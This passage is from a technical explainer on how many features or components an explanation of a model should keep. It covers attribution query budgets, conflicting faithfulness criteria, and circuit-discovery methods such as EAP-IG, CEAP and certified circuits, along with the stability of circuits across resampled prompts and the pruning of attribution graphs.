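Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated 12 features, two of which mattered. A search through all 66 pairs began to succeed close to that minimum, but the lasso needed more queries, and least squares on all the features needed more still. An exhaustive search is impossible for long texts, so an analyst who uses the lasso should plan for many more queries than the minimum.

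The limit helps to interpret unstable explanations. Below it, the feature lists will vary even if the mechanism is sparse. If they still vary far above it, density or redundancy is a more likely cause. Because the formula takes k as known, it can rule out a list that is too long for the budget, but it can't show which shorter list is right.

Using coarser features is another way to stay within a query budget. Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph into regions and tried to locate the face, the only part that affected their artificial model. With 300 queries, the results were accurate when there were few regions, worsened quickly beyond about 150 and became nearly useless around 300. The number of regions is therefore another setting, and it determines what counts as one feature before anyone chooses how many to keep.

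### Faithfulness criteria disagree

Several of the rules above rely on a measure of faithfulness, and different measures can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common ones:

- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the output changes that the attribution scores predict and those that occur when the input is perturbed. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop in the model's score when only the listed features remain. Lower is better.
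- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when the listed features are deleted. Higher is better.

They prove that, for any two of these criteria, there are cases in which one prefers explanation A and the other prefers explanation B.

Suppose a classifier's score for "negative" starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if a review contains "tedious" or "dull" (or both), and rises by 0.3 if it contains "overlong". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

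| Words listed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tedious | 0.3 | 0 |
| overlong | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| tedious, overlong | 0 | 0.3 |
| tedious, dull | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| tedious, dull, overlong | 0 | 0.8 |

With a one-word list, "tedious" scores best on sufficiency and "overlong" scores best on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is perfect with two words, because "tedious" and "overlong" reproduce the full score. Comprehensiveness keeps improving until "dull" is listed too, because "dull" can replace "tedious" if it is left in the text. A strict target therefore requires at least two words for sufficiency and three for comprehensiveness.

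None of the three criteria penalises an attribution for keeping more features. Listing the whole review gives perfect sufficiency, and allowing more nonzero scores never worsens the lowest infidelity an attribution can achieve. The analyst still has to add a limit, a target or a penalty, and what that choice means depends on the criterion.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measurement error does not fully explain the disagreement, because requiring faithfulness does not specify what an explanation claims or which comparisons should test it. Both have to be decided by how the explanation will be used. Someone checking whether a decision had adequate grounds may need only a sufficient set of features. A developer trying to stop the classifier from reacting to "tedious" also needs to know about "dull", because correcting for "tedious" alone could leave the score unchanged.

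## How many components should a circuit keep?

A circuit can omit relevant parts of the model, just as an explanation can list "tedious" but omit "dull". It also has to cover every prompt that calls for a behaviour. Its parts are usually edges, the connections between attention heads (units that move information between tokens), blocks of neurons, the input and the output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and published circuits for it range from a single edge to several thousand.

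### How an edge gets its score

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the detail that matters, such as "The dogs in the garden" and "The dog in the garden".
2. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the value that one edge carries with its value on the second prompt. This replacement is called patching, and the edge's score is the resulting change in the measure.
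4. Repeat this for every edge, and average each edge's scores over many pairs.
5. Keep the edges with the largest scores, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count two runs of the model per edge and prompt, which comes to about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Researchers therefore usually approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between an edge's two values by the gradient, the rate at which the measure responds to a small change in that edge. It scores all edges for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. The gradient can change between the two values, so a variant called EAP-IG averages it over several steps between the two prompts.

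All these methods change one edge at a time. If two edges do the same job, patching either one changes little, so both get low scores and a cut-off may exclude both.

### Conventional cut-offs

According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. A common definition of faithfulness is

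f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the measure of the behaviour, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge patched. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully patched model scores 0.

The 80% target is a convention, and the number of components needed to reach it depends on what the circuit has to match. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, could reproduce the top of a model's output distribution. An analyst who needs only the most likely next words can therefore keep far fewer components than one who needs all the probabilities.

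Even comparisons between circuits can depend on the target. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from small models trained to write steps of formal proofs. One of their methods kept the smallest circuit whose loss stayed within a budget. When they raised the budget from 0.04 to 0.08, the training conditions ranked differently by circuit size.

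Faithfulness also does not always rise steadily with circuit size. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. The full model barely shows the behaviour on such prompts, so the faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. To reduce this noise, they give each size the worst score found at that size or any larger one. An analyst with an 80% target could do the same, so that a brief crossing of the target doesn't determine the circuit's size.

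### Averaging over all sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods of finding circuits and did not want the cut-off to affect the comparison. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, join the points with straight lines and compute two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is zero if the circuits match the full model at every size.

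The two can favour different circuits because some edges work against the correct answer, and leaving them out makes a circuit better at the task than the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on one task with Gemma 2 2B, meaning that, averaged over all sizes, its circuits favoured the correct answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits help locate the parts that support a behaviour, but they overstate how strongly the model shows it.

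Neither area indicates which circuit to report, because integrating over k removes the size from the result. The areas also give little weight to circuits that a person could read, since circuits with up to 1% of the edges (325 edges in GPT-2 small) account for only 1% of the range. Suppose method A has a faithfulness of 0.5 up to that size and 1 beyond it, while method B has 1 and then 0.98. A's CMD is 0.005 and B's is about 0.02, so A ranks higher, although B is much better for anyone who wants a small circuit.

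Half of each area comes from sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges, where the benchmark takes no measurements. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing with up to half of the edges would get a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings of edges scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Integrating over the logarithm of the size would give small circuits more weight, but someone would still have to decide how much they should count.

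### The same model, resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would change with different data. They studied three small language models on three tasks:

- **Indirect object:** completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Agreement:** choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun.
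- **Greater-than:** giving a war an end year later than its start year.

They drew 100 bootstrap data sets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, at which two circuits of 20 edges share about 14.

The table gives the average overlap and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the circuits' answers differed from the full model's.

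| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The perfect overlap comes from a circuit with a single edge, and without it the average falls to 0.50. One edge isn't necessarily a simple mechanism, since each edge in GPT-2 small carries 768 numbers. The Llama circuits for agreement overlap far more than those for greater-than but fail on most prompts, probably because they have too few edges (about 16 to 28). Choosing a circuit's size by overlap could therefore select a circuit that is stable but wrong.

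Edge scores vary widely between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 10% of the mean. Edges with very large scores should therefore stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled, while those near the cut-off should enter or leave it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges could explain part of the instability.

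New prompts from the same generator gave an average overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Both are higher than the bootstrap figure, which is surprising because a new data set should differ from the original at least as much as a resampled one. A large bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct original prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The paraphrasing average also excludes the agreement task, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

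Changing the settings affected the circuits more than changing the data did. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues combined the scores using the median instead of the sum and patched in values from the altered prompt instead of average values. The resulting circuit had ten edges and shared three of them with the 28-edge reference circuit, an overlap of 0.09. Both circuits gave the wrong answer on about 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either one. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits ranged from 5 to 448 edges depending on the settings.

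They also varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, which suggests that the methods at least agree on where not to look. But half of those edges were in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only a handful were in more than 80%. (The paper gives the number as seven, but its list of the most frequent edges contains four.)

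### How much overlap is enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their results, only the single-edge circuit meets this standard.

A fixed overlap threshold is hard to interpret because overlap also depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction k of the edges have an expected overlap of about k/(2 − k). This is 0.005 when each circuit contains 1% of the edges, 0.33 when each contains half, and 1 when each contains all of them. Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on one sparse model, compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections, and found overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so a result near the threshold was barely better than chance.

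Tied scores can also inflate overlap. When Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a sparse one, the top ten attention heads had an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the software always listed tied heads in the same order. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Sheng and Fu recommend that any report of a circuit state the cut-off, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

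### What a better estimator can fix

Wu and colleagues distinguish variation between samples of similar prompts, between phrasings, and between the faithfulness scores of single prompts. The variation in faithfulness scores mostly comes from dividing by a small number, as with the 31-edge circuit. A better estimator reduces the variation between samples.

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient along the path between the two prompts. The resulting score can be wrong when the value changes at an uneven rate. Suppose an edge stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises steadily to 1 in the second half. The output rises four times as fast as the edge until the edge reaches 0.1, then stays constant. The edge contributes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the output. But the gradient is 4 for the first 55% of the path and 0 afterwards, so EAP-IG gives the edge a score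 of 4 × 0.55 = 2.2.

The method proposed by Wu and colleagues, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value during that step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (value at step k + 1 − value at step k)

With small enough steps, this gives 0.4 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, the exact form of this score ranks the branches in the same order as patching. They also prove that the EAP-IG score can rank them wrongly.

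In tests on four models, with four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, and were comparably faithful. So part of the instability came from the estimator rather than the model. But CEAP only ranks the edges, so the analyst still has to decide how many to keep.

### Rephrased prompts can use different circuits

The model seems to process some phrasings differently from others, so a better estimator doesn't remove the variation between them. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

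This is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. They averaged over whole data sets, which may have hidden differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the agreement task.

Averaging over prompts that use different mechanisms can produce one circuit that contains them all. Rai and colleagues showed this deliberately by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept the top 5% of edges:

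| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit mostly combines two mechanisms, even though it looks like the best of the three circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the other circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit, and 2% were in neither.

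Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of one task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in seven, neither did. The circuits in those seven pairs still had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.03 expected by chance, so the near-total separation that Wu and colleagues found doesn't occur in every task.

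The number of edges a circuit needs can depend on how varied the prompts are. A data set with a single template may give a small circuit that fails on other phrasings, while a broad data set may give a large circuit that no single prompt uses in full. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by edge scores, then finding one circuit for each group. This can give smaller, more specific circuits, but the analyst has to decide how many groups to make.

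Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse weights would force a model to use one circuit for all phrasings of a task. They used OpenAI's weight-sparse models and two coding tasks, one of which was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In sparser models, circuits for different phrasings overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount. The sparser models may have reused the same components for unrelated purposes, so the greater overlap is not good evidence that they had merged their methods for one task.

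### Keeping edges by vote

Some researchers use resampling to choose the edges, as stability selection does for variables. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, look for edges that consistently help or consistently hurt the correct answer. Across ten samples, the scores of 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small changed sign on the indirect-object task. They drop an edge unless the interval

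μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores over τ bootstrap samples.

This test is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of an edge's average score, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow. With a threshold of zero, an edge passes if its average is at least 0.62 standard errors from zero when there are ten samples, or 0.06 when there are 1,000. Taking more bootstrap samples therefore tends to keep more edges in the circuit, even if the threshold stays the same.

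On the benchmark's validation data, the filter improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened CMD in four of them, raising it from 0.03 to 0.28 for the small model Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. So the filter helped find edges that support the correct answer but often made the circuits a worse match for the model.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an exact search for the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness hardly improved. Inaccurate edge scores therefore seem to be a bigger problem than the selection method.

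*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) comes closer to stability selection. The method creates 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts by deleting each prompt with probability p, then finds a circuit on each subsample. A component enters the final circuit if it appears in clearly more than a share τ (for instance, 95%) of these circuits. The method excludes components that are almost always absent and abstains on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

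Anani and colleagues guarantee that each decision holds if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The random deletion removes all r changed prompts with probability pʳ, and the changes then make no difference. They can therefore shift a component's selection probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ stays above one half as long as this shift is no larger than τ − ½, which gives the formula. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the largest such r is 1.

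The proof covers less than the stated guarantee because it does not establish that the circuit itself stays the same. In this example, changing one prompt could lower a component's selection probability from just over 95% to just over 55%. A majority of subsamples would still select the component, but the method would drop it because its probability would be below the 95% cut-off.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the patching method or the way scores are computed, which mattered most in the tests by Méloux and colleagues. It doesn't limit the number of irrelevant components either, whereas the theorem for stability selection does under its assumptions.

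Strong guarantees require deleting most of the data. In one language experiment, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 99%, which gave a guarantee for 50 changes. Each subsample contains one prompt on average, so the vote favours components that matter for almost any single prompt. If a task has several mechanisms, this could exclude every component specific to only one of them.

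In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits answered every test prompt correctly with 38 to 75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed. The certified circuit for the indirect-object task still had about 4,200 edges. Méloux and colleagues typically found circuits of about 20 edges for the same model and task, but these disagreed with the model on about 11% of prompts. The papers measure error differently, but the comparison shows how much a circuit's size can depend on how much error is accepted.

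The results for image models look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. Also, a circuit that correctly classifies images the model gets wrong isn't a faithful account of the model.

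### Pruning an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid averaging across prompts by explaining one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first replaces the model's neuron blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts what the blocks add to the model's activations, using latents that can each write to several layers. About 100 latents are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges between them.

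To prune the graph, the method estimates each node's influence on the output through all paths. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, gives the formula. It takes the absolute strengths of the edges into each node and divides them by their total, which gives a matrix A. The influence of one node on another is then the corresponding entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

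where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on.

Suppose the output receives 75% of its input from node a and 25% from node b, and b receives half of its input from a and half from c. The influence of a is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, that of b is 0.25 and that of c is 0.125. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), following the procedure of Ameisen and colleagues, keeps the fewest nodes that account for 80% of the total influence and the fewest edges that account for 98%. Here a alone accounts for 70% and a and b together for 90%, so the 80% threshold drops c. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a default of 95% for nodes, which would keep all three.

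Ameisen and colleagues report that their default pruning settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. The pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar latents by hand and draw a much smaller diagram. Their choices of transcoder penalty, pruning thresholds and grouping all affect how sparse that diagram is.

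Researchers tested the diagrams by changing groups of latents in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", suppressing the group for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the model works out the sum's last digit and rough size separately. Across prompts, the results generally agreed with the diagrams, with some deviations.

Loosening the pruning threshold cannot recover parts of the mechanism that are missing from the full graph. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns. The graph also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed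 to reconstruct, but these have no incoming edges, so their causes remain unknown.
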